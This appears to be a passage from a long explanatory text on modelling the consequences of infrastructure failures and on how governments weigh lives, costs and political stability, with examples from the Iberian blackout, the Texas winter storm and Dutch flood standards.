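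Suppose the power fails in a town whose water tower holds enough for 12 hours. The hospital has diesel for 48 hours, but its own stored water lasts only 6 hours after the tower runs dry. It therefore has to close at hour 18, although its generators could run for another 30 hours. The hospital stays open if power returns after 16 hours but closes if the outage lasts 20, so a small error in the predicted length of an outage can make a large difference to the predicted harm.

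Real systems also contain loops, since the engineers restarting the grid need working phones. Analysts can simulate these hour by hour. Another kind of model, adapted from the economist Wassily Leontief's input-output tables, calculates how partial losses feed back on each other. Suppose losing all power would cut water output by 40%, and losing all water would cut power output by 20% because power stations need cooling. If a storm disables half the power supply, then

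power loss = 50% + 0.2 × water loss

water loss = 0.4 × power loss

The solution is a 54% loss of power and a 22% loss of water. The method can cover a whole economy, but it models effects as proportional, so it would miss the moment when the hospital's water runs out. Analysts often take the coefficients from trade between industries, which may understate a hospital's dependence on water because water is cheap.

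Planners who work sector by sector tend to overlook these links. In March 2025 a fire at the North Hyde electricity substation in west London shut Heathrow Airport. According to Building's *How government is seeking to reduce risk to critical national infrastructure*, Britain's energy system operator criticised the lack of attention to connections between systems. The British government has since raised its impact score for a water supply failure to 5, the maximum. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) attributes the change to new analysis that found much greater effects on essential services than officials had expected. A utility that shuts off power to prevent fires can set off the same chain of failures.

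### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 continental Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. ENTSO-E announced the panel's factual report in *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) and called the blackout Europe's most significant power system event in over two decades.

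The panel published its final report in March 2026. By then the panel had 49 members from grid operators and regulators, and its chairs came from two operators that the blackout had not affected. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of interacting factors, including oscillations on the grid, gaps in voltage control, differences in how voltage was regulated, and rapid disconnections of generators in Spain.

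Excessive voltage can spread through a grid because generators disconnect to avoid damage. If those generators were helping to hold the voltage down, it rises further and more generators disconnect. An event tree that treated each disconnection as independent would make a national collapse look almost impossible. The first generators disconnected at 12:32, and the cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Nobody could have prepared hospitals or water utilities in that time, so the harm depended on the backups already in place and on how long the outage lasted.

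Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900. Power Peak Digest reports that by 15:30, operators in Spain had created eight "islands", areas of the grid restarted by generators that need no outside supply. Some of the first attempts failed. Portugal's transmission system was fully back at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00, about 12 and 16 hours after the collapse. In the imaginary town above, a 12-hour outage would have ended just as the water tower ran dry, and a 16-hour outage would have ended with only two hours to spare at the hospital.

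Energy is the natural unit for lost supply. Multiplying Spain's lost demand by 16 hours gives 410 gigawatt-hours, which is too high because many customers got their power back sooner. If power had returned at a steady rate over those 16 hours, the total would be about half that. A consequence model given only the size and total duration of the blackout could therefore be wrong by a factor of two before it estimated any harm to people.

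The investigations are much more useful for testing models of the grid than for testing models of how a blackout affects people. The stated purpose of ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) was to analyse the sequence of events, the root causes and the restoration. Testing a full consequence profile would also require records of deaths, hospital closures and business losses, and these records can be unreliable even years later.

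### Counting deaths in Texas

In February 2021 a winter storm left more than 4.5 million homes in Texas without power, many of them for days in freezing weather. The state health department eventually attributed 246 deaths to the storm. BuzzFeed News estimated in May 2021 that the storm had killed about 702 people in the week of the worst outages, with a 95% range of 426 to 978. Its central estimate is almost three times the official count, and even the low end is about 70% higher.

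The two figures come from different methods. The official count includes only deaths that the certifier, or an epidemiologist who reviewed the records, linked to the storm. This works well for hypothermia or carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator. But a man with heart disease who dies in an unheated flat may be recorded only as a heart death, and a dialysis patient who missed treatment may be recorded only as a kidney death.

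To estimate excess mortality, the analyst uses earlier years to predict how many people would normally have died that week and subtracts this from the number who did die, whatever the stated causes. The method counts the heart patient but cannot identify him, and the result depends on the prediction. In February 2021 the analyst also had to separate storm deaths from Covid-19 deaths. A storm can also prevent some deaths, for example by keeping drivers off the road, and the excess includes only the net effect.

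The official count of 246 deaths is probably too low, though the exact total is uncertain. It misses deaths that nobody linked to the storm, and BuzzFeed News's entire estimated range is above it. A consequence model fitted to the official count could underestimate deaths in the next long winter blackout by a factor of about 1.7 to 4.

Neither number isolates the effect of the blackout, because some people would have died of cold or in road accidents even if the power had stayed on. A regulator deciding whether to make power companies protect their equipment against frost needs to know how many deaths a working grid would have prevented. The regulator would have to estimate that separately, for instance by comparing districts that lost power with equally cold districts that kept it.

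### Estimating political effects

An infrastructure failure can also change a country's politics. The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants, and that the left-wing government rejected claims that these policies had made the grid vulnerable. An analyst can try to estimate the probability and size of such effects, as with deaths, but the value weights should determine how much they count.

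The first task is to define political stability. The Dutch government's risk analysts define social and political stability as the undisturbed existence of a social climate in which individuals can function and groups can live together within the country's democratic order, according to RIVM, the national public health institute that publishes their work. This definition covers a society and its constitution, so a cabinet losing an ordinary election would not count as a loss of stability.

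RIVM's *National Risk Assessment* (2025) divides this interest into three criteria: disruption of daily life, violation of the democratic constitutional system, and societal impact. Analysts score each from A (limited) to E (catastrophic), using ANV's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022). The bodies behind this guide include the Clingendael institute for international relations, an economic research firm, the justice ministry's research centre, and the civilian and military intelligence services.

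The British approach leaves less room for politics. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment. The register scores overall impact from 1 to 5 across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Behaviour is the closest of these to social stability. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) defines it as including changes in how individuals act and "levels of public outrage".

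| | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Social and political effects | Daily life, the democratic constitutional system, societal impact | Mainly behaviour, including public outrage |
| Who assesses them | A network of research institutes and government bodies | The department responsible for the risk, with review by outside and government experts |
| Scale | A to E | 0 to 5 for each dimension, 1 to 5 overall |

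The UK has no separate dimension for damage to democratic institutions. The 2026 register adds interference in democracy, but only as a threat in its own right. The Dutch method also lets analysts score harm to the constitutional system as a consequence of another event, such as a flood that forces officials to postpone an election.

When departments score their own risks, the people who know the subject best make the estimates, but they may be reluctant to predict outrage at their own failures. Outside review partly guards against this. A government document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists a Behavioural Sciences Expert Group among the reviewers.

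Some scores on these scales are based on measured quantities and others on expert judgement. In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), 201 to 1,000 deaths score 4 and more than 1,000 score 5, so anyone with a reliable death count can check the score. The register's published examples of the scale cover deaths, casualties and economic cost, but not outrage. A 4 for outrage is an expert's judgement, and another expert could reasonably choose 3.

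The overall score also depends on how the separate scores are combined, and evidence alone doesn't determine which method to use. The 2015 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* averaged five scores, so an emergency rated 5 for deaths and 0 for everything else would have scored 1 overall. Under the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences drive the overall score, so low scores elsewhere are much less likely to hide a single severe effect.

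These registers help governments prepare for emergencies, but an analyst cannot copy their scores into a consequence profile. The UK scores describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. They do not cover milder and more probable versions, or how outcomes would differ between decisions.

### What surveys and counts can show

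Analysts can measure some political effects by counting displaced people, protests, arrests and votes, and by tracking trust through surveys. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) covered more than 10,000 adults. The *Publieksmonitor Scoping Paper* (2025) from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, proposes a regular survey of where Dutch citizens feel threatened, lose trust or feel connected to each other.

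A UK survey of 10,000 randomly chosen respondents can measure national trust to within about one percentage point, but only about two of them would come from a valley with 12,000 inhabitants. To measure trust there, the emergency manager would need a local survey, preferably one carried out before the emergency.

A fall in trust after a blackout may also have other causes. Spain's islands kept their power in the April 2025 blackout, so they could serve as a comparison. As an invented example, if trust in government had fallen by six points on the mainland and two on the islands over the same month, a rough estimate of the blackout's effect would be four points. The comparison would fail if islanders who watched the blackout on television were just as angry about it as people on the mainland.

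Other effects are harder to observe. The Dutch national security strategy once defined social and psychological impact to include fear, anger and apathy across the whole population, whether or not people showed them. An analyst can survey people about their feelings, but judging whether those feelings threaten the constitution also requires a theory of how anger turns into unrest, and experts disagree about such theories.

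For the dam, "an evacuation would harm stability" is too vague to check. An analyst could instead estimate a 10% chance that more than 500 people protest in the county town within a month of a needless evacuation. With enough such forecasts, the county could test their calibration as it would for forecasts of burst pipes. Any remaining judgement about the county's political stability could appear beside the forecast, with the name of the expert who made it.

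Publishing a political forecast can change the outcome. If officials announce that fuel stations may run dry, drivers fill their tanks and the stations run dry sooner. A warning of unrest might instead lead the county to send aid and hold public meetings, and nobody protests. The forecast would then look too pessimistic, as a pipe model does when crews repair the pipes it ranks as riskiest. An estimate of a political effect should state whether it assumes publication and how it assumes officials will respond. If the manager can choose whether to publish, each option needs its own profile.

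## Weighing lives, costs and political stability

The profile for the dam lists deaths, dollars, nights away from home and willingness to obey the next order. Before the emergency manager can choose, someone has to set value weights, the numbers or priority rules that determine how much each of these counts against the others. Even a manager who decides by instinct applies weights, though she may be unable to state them.

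### The value of a statistical life

Economists usually start from what people would pay for their own safety. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from contaminated water, and each would pay $1,300 for a filter that removes the danger. The filters would prevent one death on average, and the group would pay $13 million for them. This is the value of a statistical life, the sum a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death:

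value = payment per person ÷ reduction in risk = $1,300 ÷ 0.0001 = $13 million

Each person in the group has put a price on a small change in her own risk without knowing whose death the filters will prevent, so $13 million is not a sum that anyone has agreed to die for.

Researchers get the $1,300 from surveys or from wages. A survey might ask what people would pay for a safer car. A wage study might find that roofers earn $1,300 a year more than similar workers whose annual risk of death is lower by 1 in 10,000. Both methods have known faults. In surveys, many people offer about the same sum for a small reduction in risk as for one twice as large, so the estimate depends on which reduction the interviewer mentions. In wage studies, workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, may have few other jobs to choose from, or may mind danger less than most people do.

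The figure also becomes unreliable for large risks. If everyone stays at home, a resident of the upper valley has about a 1-in-200 chance of dying before Thursday (2% × 80% × 30%). That is 48 times the risk in the filter example, so scaling up the payment gives $62,400 per resident. Many families could not raise that much, and others would gladly pay more. *The Green Book* (2026), the guide to appraising public spending from Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, states that its own values are not intended for use in emergencies or rescues. The manager can still use the value of a statistical life as a benchmark for what governments normally spend on safety, but not as a measure of what the people below the dam would pay tonight.

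Willingness to pay rises with income, so a survey confined to a poor town would put a lower value on safety there. Governments usually avoid this by applying one national average to everyone. Damage to property raises the same problem. HM Treasury's guide allows analysts to multiply the gains and losses of an income group by

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

A town with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.5. An embankment that prevents $50 million of losses there would count for more than one that prevents $100 million of losses in a town with average incomes. Analysts must show the result with and without the weights, so that ministers can see how the weights change it.

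### Official figures and a change of practice

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, last updated March 2026) currently puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million, in 2025 prices and incomes. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The department has used the same method since 2013, and the increase reflects only higher prices and real incomes.

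British figures are much lower. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* divides this into £1,694,000 for the human cost and £570,000 for financial costs such as lost output. At recent exchange rates the total is about $3 million, between a fifth and a quarter of the US figure.

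Part of the gap comes from method, since the US figure rests mainly on wage studies and the British one on surveys. *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, from the transport research company TRL, notes that Britain's willingness-to-pay method has not changed since 1997. Philip Thomas, an academic critic, objects that the British figure depends on a survey of just 167 people. The London Economic reports that he would replace the figure with £8.59 million, using a method that balances safety spending against the life expectancy it adds. A sample of 167 is weak support for a national policy. HM Treasury itself regards such surveys as unreliable and prefers evidence of what people actually do.

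The dollar value placed on a life could determine whether the valley is evacuated. Compared with posting a crew at the dam, an evacuation costs about $12.3 million for each additional life it saves. That cost is justified if a life is valued at $14.2 million but not if it is valued at $3 million, not counting the nights away from home or the loss of trust.

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting ozone and fine particles. The change appeared in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on combustion turbines. EPA argued that its earlier comparisons had conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified, and said it would look for alternative techniques, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking*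 (2026). EPA still reports the quantity of emissions avoided. It also still estimates the cost of compliance, at about $22.6 million a year for this rule, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*.

Economists objected. Newsday reports that W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the US method, called assigning zero value to expected lives saved "unprecedented". Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* rebuts the agency's arguments point by point and accuses it of abandoning its own guidelines.

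A reader who has costs in dollars and benefits in tonnes of pollution cannot tell whether the rule is worth having. EPA did not formally set the value of a life at zero, but HM Treasury warns that leaving safety out of an appraisal effectively does this. EPA's complaint about false precision is at least as much about the science as about the dollar value of a life. If the agency is unsure how many deaths a small cut in pollution prevents, it could publish a wide range of deaths without changing the value it places on each life.

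### The value of lost load

Grid operators also need a weight for outages. The value of lost load is the monetary value of one unit of electricity that customers wanted but did not get. If a household would have used 1 kilowatt-hour during an evening outage and wants £10 in compensation, its value of lost load is £10 per kilowatt-hour, or £10,000 per megawatt-hour. For businesses, analysts can divide lost output by the electricity that would have produced it. They can also look at what customers spend on backup generators.

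A widely used British figure of £16,940 per megawatt-hour comes from London Economics (2013), in *The Value of Lost Load (VoLL) for Electricity in Great Britain*. The consultants asked households and small businesses what compensation they would want for an outage during peak winter demand. Asking what they would pay to avoid the same outage gives much lower answers, because many customers think they have already paid for a reliable supply. Either question can be defended, and choosing between them means deciding whether customers have a right to the electricity or must pay to avoid losing it.

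Spain's April 2025 blackout, with perhaps 205 gigawatt-hours of lost supply, would have cost about €2 billion at an illustrative €10,000 per megawatt-hour. This calculation uses the same value for a swimming pool's electricity as for a dialysis machine's. It also values every hour of an outage equally, although losing heating is an inconvenience at first and can be deadly by the thirtieth hour.

Californian regulators replaced weighted scores with dollar values in 2022. In *Risk Modeling for Energy Utility Investments*, Borden (2023), a utility consultant, explains that they combine the value of lost load with the value of a statistical life. He lists transparency among the advantages of this approach but notes that some consequences have no readily available dollar equivalent. Combining the two values can also count a harm twice. If survey respondents asked for more compensation for an outage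 because they feared for a sick relative, the value of lost load already partly covers deaths, and an analyst who adds deaths separately will overstate the total.

### Swing weighting

When an effect has no trusted price, analysts can ask decision-makers directly how much it matters, using a method called swing weighting. Suppose the dam holds and the county must choose a permanent repair. In this example, "deaths" means expected deaths over the next 30 years.

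| | Patch | Reinforce | Replace | Swing from worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 million | $60 million | $120 million | $100 million |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 deaths |
| Days without piped water | 10 | 30 | 60 | 50 days |

The analyst asks county officials to imagine a repair with the worst figure in every row: $120 million, 10 deaths and 60 days without water. The analyst then asks them to choose one row to change to its best figure. They choose deaths, so preventing the 10 deaths gets 100 points. They would choose cost next, and they judge saving $100 million to be 80% as valuable as preventing the deaths, so it gets 80 points. Ending the water cuts 50 days sooner gets 20 points. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for deaths, 0.4 for cost and 0.1 for water.

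Each repair then gets a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) in each row, in proportion to where it falls in the range. Reinforcing the dam scores 0.7 for deaths, 0.6 for cost and 0.6 for water, so its weighted total is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.65. Patching and replacing the dam both total 0.5, so the county should reinforce it.

The points also imply a dollar value for each death. If 10 deaths are worth 100 points and $100 million is worth 80, one death is worth $12.5 million. Officials who would have refused to name that figure can revise their answers if it seems wrong.

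A weight is meaningful only for the range of outcomes it covers. Suppose new tests show that the dam is sounder than the engineers thought, and the expected deaths fall to 2 for the patch, 0.6 for reinforcement and 0 for replacement. An analyst who keeps the old weights gets the same totals and still recommends reinforcement. But the weight of 0.5 now covers 2 deaths instead of 10, so it implies a value of $62.5 million per death, which nobody agreed to. If the officials still value a death at $12.5 million, the swing in deaths should get only 20 points. Patching then scores 0.83 and reinforcement 0.62, so the county should patch.

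For the same reason, asking people to rate the importance of safety relative to cost on a scale of 1 to 10 does not produce a useful answer. Von Nitzsch and Weber found in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) that even people who see the ranges tend to adjust their weights too little when the ranges change. Adding up the rows also assumes that they do not interact. Thirty days without piped water may be tolerable in spring but dangerous in a heatwave, so a single weight for water cannot represent both cases.

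### Rules that do not trade everything off

With any set of weights like these, a large enough saving can justify any risk to a small group of people. Many safety regulators prevent this by setting an upper limit on individual risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that an industrial activity should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year, or any worker to more than 1 in 1,000.

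Other limits apply to accidents that kill many people at once. Under HSE's guidance, an accident with 50 or more deaths is intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Under a Dutch guide value for hazardous industrial sites, an accident with at least 10 deaths is acceptable at most once in 100,000 years, and one with at least 100 deaths at most once in 10 million years. An accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer, so the Dutch rule includes a risk attitude, a strong aversion to large disasters.

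Regulators wrote these limits for permanent hazards, but they show how a limit differs from a price. With a crew at the dam, a resident of the upper valley would still have about a 1-in-560 chance of dying before Thursday. A manager who applied the British individual limit to the emergency would have to keep looking for ways to reduce that risk, even if evacuation cost $12 million or $120 million per life saved. Limits have weaknesses too. A limit of 1 in 10,000 puts risks of 1 in 9,900 and 1 in 10,100 in different categories, and limits don't help a manager choose among options that all meet them.

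British law requires employers to reduce risks within the limits as far as is "reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that employers may stop only when the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* sets out how its inspectors apply this test. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a pipeline operator would not spend £6 million to prevent one expected death valued at £2.264 million, but it would have to if costs counted as grossly disproportionate only above three times the benefit.

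No statute fixes that multiple, so companies have to argue their own case. Evidence at the Sizewell B nuclear power station inquiry in the 1980s suggested about 2 for low risks to the public and up to 10 for high ones. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, found in 2025 that the industry tested reasonable practicability inconsistently. A year later ORR reported that an industry body had introduced a training course and updated its guidance and cost-benefit tool.

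### The Dutch flood standards

The Netherlands has used most of these methods for a single problem, the strength of its flood defences. In February 1953 a North Sea storm surge killed 1,836 people there. The government set up the Delta Committee, and the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out for it how high the dykes should be. His *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956) treats the question as one of minimising total cost. In simplified form:

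total cost = kX + pV/δ, where p = p₀e^(−αX)

X is the height added to the dyke in metres, and k is the cost per metre. The yearly probability of a flood, p, starts at p₀ and falls as the dyke rises, at a rate set by α. V is the loss a flood would cause, and dividing by the discount rate δ turns the expected yearly loss into a single sum today. Building higher is worthwhile until another centimetre costs as much as the losses it prevents, which happens when

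p = kδ / (αV)

Suppose a metre of dyke costs €100 million, the discount rate is 2%, α is 2.5 (so each metre makes a flood about 12 times less likely) and a flood would destroy €10 billion of property. The best flood probability is then 1 in 12,500 a year. If the flood would also kill 1,000 people and the analyst values each death at €7 million, V rises to €17 billion and the best probability falls to about 1 in 21,000. Because the formula counts losses only in money, its user must either give the deaths a monetary value or leave them out.

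For central Holland, the committee's analysts calculated an optimum of about 1 in 125,000. Its final report in 1960 recommended that dykes there withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. The difference between the two figures is smaller than it appears, because a well-built dyke is stronger than its design level requires.

In 2008 a second Delta Committee proposed making floods ten times less likely everywhere. Economists and engineers then compared costs and benefits area by area and found that the extra protection was worth its cost only in some places. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam et al., 2014) estimates that limiting the extra protection to those places saves about €8 billion.

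The standards in force since 2017 combine three criteria. By 2050, nobody living behind the main defences should have more than a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. A cost-benefit analysis, which values a death at just under €7 million, may justify more protection. The government can also tighten the standard where a flood could kill many people at once or disable vital services.

In an imaginary village, half the residents would leave before a flood and 2% of those who stayed would die. The individual limit therefore requires a flood probability of at most 1 in 1,000 a year (0.001 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 1 in 100,000). Because the village has few houses, the cost-benefit analysis might justify a standard of only 1 in 300, so the stricter individual limit applies. In a city with the same death rate, the property at stake might justify a standard of 1 in 10,000, which is stricter than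 the individual limit requires and would apply instead. Most stretches of dyke now have a standard between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000. The dyke protecting the Borssele nuclear power station has a standard of 1 in 1,000,000.

The research institute Deltares and CPB, the government's economic forecasting bureau, did much of the estimating. The Delta Commissioner, an official who coordinates flood policy, developed the proposal with the provinces, municipalities and regional water boards. The cabinet adopted it, and parliament wrote the standards into the Water Act. Since 2024 the standards have been in a decree under a new planning law, and the government can amend that decree without a new act of parliament.

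This separates estimating from deciding about as clearly as any country has, but some value judgements still entered through the calculations. The analysts had to use a price for a death and a discount rate, and parliament voted on the resulting standards rather than on those figures. The individual limit was easier to debate because any member of parliament could understand guaranteeing the same minimum safety to a farmer in Zeeland and a banker in Amsterdam, and could vote for it knowing that it would sometimes cost more than it saved.

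### What political stability might mean

When officials say that an outage or an evacuation would threaten stability, they may mean quite different things. In one sense, stability is a public good in itself. People value living under a working constitution, with courts that sit and elections that happen on time, so a postponed election is a loss even if it causes no deaths or costs.

A concern about stability can also be a concern about later deaths and costs. The manager may worry about trust after a needless evacuation only because residents who ignore the next order could drown. If so, the harm belongs in the row for deaths. Suppose an analyst estimates that lost trust will cause 0.3 deaths on average in future emergencies, worth about $4 million at the US figure. If the manager then subtracts another $4 million for "lost trust", she counts the same harm twice. She can avoid this by asking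 how much she would mind the loss of trust if it caused no further deaths or costs, and giving a separate weight only to that.

The remaining meaning of political stability is the officeholder's own interest. A governor facing an election might restore power first in marginal districts, or put off an unpopular evacuation, and call this protecting stability. Many people would exclude such reasons altogether. Defenders of electoral pressure reply that fear of losing office makes officials care about voters' safety, but the evidence for this is weak in the case of prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. An official who spent money to win votes would therefore spend too little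 on prevention. One test for such self-interest is whether the official would give stability the same weight if the rival party were in office.

Even the part of stability that is a public good has no accepted price. HM Treasury accepts that analysts often cannot express the benefits of national security in money, and suggests using a switching value, which is how much an unpriced benefit would have to be worth to change the decision. At $14.2 million per life, the extra 1.2 lives saved by evacuating instead of posting a crew are worth $17 million, and saving them costs $14.8 million, so the switching value is $2.2 million. The manager should post the crew if she judges that avoiding both the loss of public trust and 24,000 nights away from home is worth more than that. She doesn't need an exact price for either.

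### Who should set the weights

A legislature has the best claim to decide what the public should pay for safety, because voters can remove its members. But legislators are often vague. British law, for example, requires what is "reasonably practicable", which left courts and regulators to work out the numbers. A regulator can publish a figure, apply it consistently and update it every year, as the US Department of Transportation does. The EPA's change shows the risk of leaving the decision to a regulator, which can drop a weight it has set.

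People who bear the risk often raise matters that officials have left out. The National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process* lists fairness, prevention and rights among them. One of its cases is Chester, Pennsylvania, a largely low-income Black city that already had two oil refineries and a waste incinerator. When a company proposed a soil decontamination plant there, state officials planned to estimate only that plant's health risk. Community representatives objected that the city already had more than its share of pollution, and the EPA's regional office agreed to study the combined risk. No choice of weights could have fixed the original plan, because its risk profile left out the combined burden that residents cared about.

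Letting only the people at risk set the weights would create a different problem, because residents below a dam have every reason to put a very high value on their safety if taxpayers elsewhere will pay for it. The taxpayers have the opposite incentive. A citizens' panel, whose members are drawn by lot and hear from experts before they deliberate, can include both groups. However, a panel of fifty people cannot represent a country precisely, and its conclusions may depend on who briefs its members.

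Participatory value evaluation, which researchers at Delft University of Technology helped develop, reaches many more people. Participants see a list of public projects with their costs and estimated effects, and choose a set that fits a fixed government budget. Researchers infer the weights from thousands of these choices. Participants spend public money instead of their own, so a poor person's answer counts as much as a rich person's. Mouter, Koster and Dekker applied the method to Dutch flood protection in 2021. In 2020 about 30,000 people used it to advise the Dutch government on which Covid-19 restrictions to lift. The consultation was open to anyone, so its participants were not a random sample. They also had to accept the organisers' list of options and estimates of their effects.

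The Dutch arrangement is a good starting point for infrastructure. Elected representatives set the minimum protection, and a regulator publishes the prices for choices above it. Panels and surveys can show where those prices differ from what the public wants. All of this has to happen before an emergency, because a manager with water seeping through the dam has no time to consult 30,000 people and should not have to decide the value of a life on her own.

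### Can lives and money be compared?

Some philosophers hold that lives and money are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. On this view, putting any price on a death misdescribes what people owe each other, as putting a price on a friendship would.

The usual reply is that every budget implies a rate of exchange between money and lives. A county that rejects a $5 million flood barrier expected to save one life has acted as if that life were worth less than $5 million, whatever its officials believe. If the county spends $50 million per life saved on another hazard, it could save more people by moving some of that money to the barrier. Tengs and Graham estimated in the 1990s that the United States could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year by reallocating what it already spent on a set of life-saving measures.

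Those who reject the comparison reply that a rate calculated afterwards from a budget does not necessarily reflect anyone's value judgement. The county may have rejected the barrier because it would have flooded another village, or because the residents had chosen to build on cheap land after being warned. It may spend more per life on workers it ordered into danger than on climbers who chose to take the risk. Equalising the rates would ignore distinctions that people have good reasons to make.

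In another argument, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, officials compare a plan that saves more lives with one that preserves a historic town, and find neither better. If the plans were exactly equal in value, cutting $1,000 from the cost of the second would make it better. Most people would still be undecided, which suggests that the plans were not equal and that there is no exact rate for trading lives against preservation.

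The budget argument shows that officials have to choose and that widely different rates need a reason, but not that every reasonable choice depends on one exact rate. A range is often enough. Suppose the manager will say only that preventing a death is worth between $5 million and $30 million. Posting a crew at the dam saves lives at about $56,000 each, so it is better than doing nothing at every rate she accepts. Evacuating instead of posting a crew costs $12.3 million for each additional life saved. That is within her range, so the range doesn't settle that choice and she has to make it on other grounds.

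## Turning probabilities and weights into a decision

A choice between acting and waiting needs only one division to combine a probability with value weights. The cost of acting, divided by the average loss it would prevent, gives the probability above which acting is worthwhile. Suppose a council can grit a road tonight for $10,000, which would prevent all accidents caused by ice. If ice forms and the road hasn't been gritted, those accidents will cost $100,000 on average. Doing nothing therefore costs p × $100,000 on average, where p is the probability of ice, so the council should grit the road if p is above $10,000 / $100,000, or 10%.

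In general, a precaution that costs C and fully prevents a loss L is worth taking when pL > C, or

p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. The council's value judgements all enter through C and L, and none of them enter through p.

Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss model. About a century ago, the meteorologist Anders Ångström described forecast users by the ratio of protection cost to "risked value", according to *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting*. Forecasters still use the cost-loss model to judge machine-learned weather models. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced one such weather model, compares how valuable forecasts are to users with different thresholds and concentrates on ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 for severe weather.

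The rule depends on the forecast probabilities being accurate. If a model doubles every probability, a council that follows the rule will grit roads with only a 5% chance of ice. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) therefore treats C/L as the right threshold only for a perfectly calibrated forecast. For each ratio, it reports the value a council could get from the best of several thresholds, which is more than the council would get if it had to choose a threshold in advance.

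### Precautions that only partly work

Few precautions prevent the whole loss. If a precaution prevents a share e of it, the threshold rises to C/(eL). If grit prevented only half of the accidents, it would be worth spreading when the chance of ice was above 20%.

A more general version also covers precautions that do harm of their own:

threshold = a / (a + b)

Here a is how much worse acting is than waiting if nothing fails, and b is how much better acting is if the failure happens. For the dam, the emergency manager rated a needless evacuation 1 point worse than staying, and an evacuation before a breach 90 points better. Her threshold is therefore 1/91, or 1.1%, and her colleague's is 3/91, or 3.3%. The engineers' estimate of 2% falls between the two, which is why she and her colleague disagreed about evacuating.

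People may also ignore a warning. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, give the expected cost of a warning as qC + (1 − q)pL, where q is the probability that people act on it. The threshold stays at C/L, because people who ignore the warning neither pay for the precaution nor benefit from it. In an evacuation, however, the county pays for buses and shelters however many people use them. If the whole cost were fixed in this way, the threshold would double when only half of the residents obeyed. Any harm from residents ignoring later orders is part of a, the cost of a needless evacuation.

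### A power line in fire weather

In an invented example, a utility must decide whether to shut off a power line on a dry, windy night. If the line stays on, it has a 0.0005 chance (1 in 2,000) of starting a fire that would kill 5 people and destroy $800 million of property. Shutting it off prevents the fire but costs $0.5 million and causes 0.01 expected deaths, for example among people who depend on medical equipment at home.

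With a life valued at $13 million, shutting the line off costs $0.63 million (0.5 + 0.01 × 13) and the fire would cost $865 million (800 + 5 × 13). The threshold probability for shutting it off is 0.63/865, about 0.00073. The probability of a fire is lower, so the utility should leave the line on.

No value of life would justify shutting the line off at this probability. Leaving it on causes 0.0025 expected deaths and $400,000 of expected damage, compared with 0.01 deaths and $500,000 for shutting it off, so leaving it on is better on both counts. Raising the value of life to $130 million raises the threshold for a shutoff to 1.8/1,450, about 0.00124, because outages also kill.

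The weight on lives affects the decision only if the probability of a fire is between 0.000625 and 0.002. In that range, a shutoff saves money but leads to more deaths on average. Below that range, leaving the line on is better for both money and lives, and above it, a shutoff is better for both.

If the utility's regulator adds $1 billion to the cost of a disaster for its political effects, such as a loss of trust in the government, the threshold falls to 0.63/1,865, or about 0.00034, and the utility should shut the line off, even though the estimates haven't changed. Over 2,000 nights like this one, the utility could expect one fire, with 5 deaths and $800 million of damage, if it always left the line on, and 20 deaths and $1 billion of costs if it always shut it off. A regulator who adds the $1 billion is accepting 15 more deaths and $200 million of extra costs to avoid one disaster.

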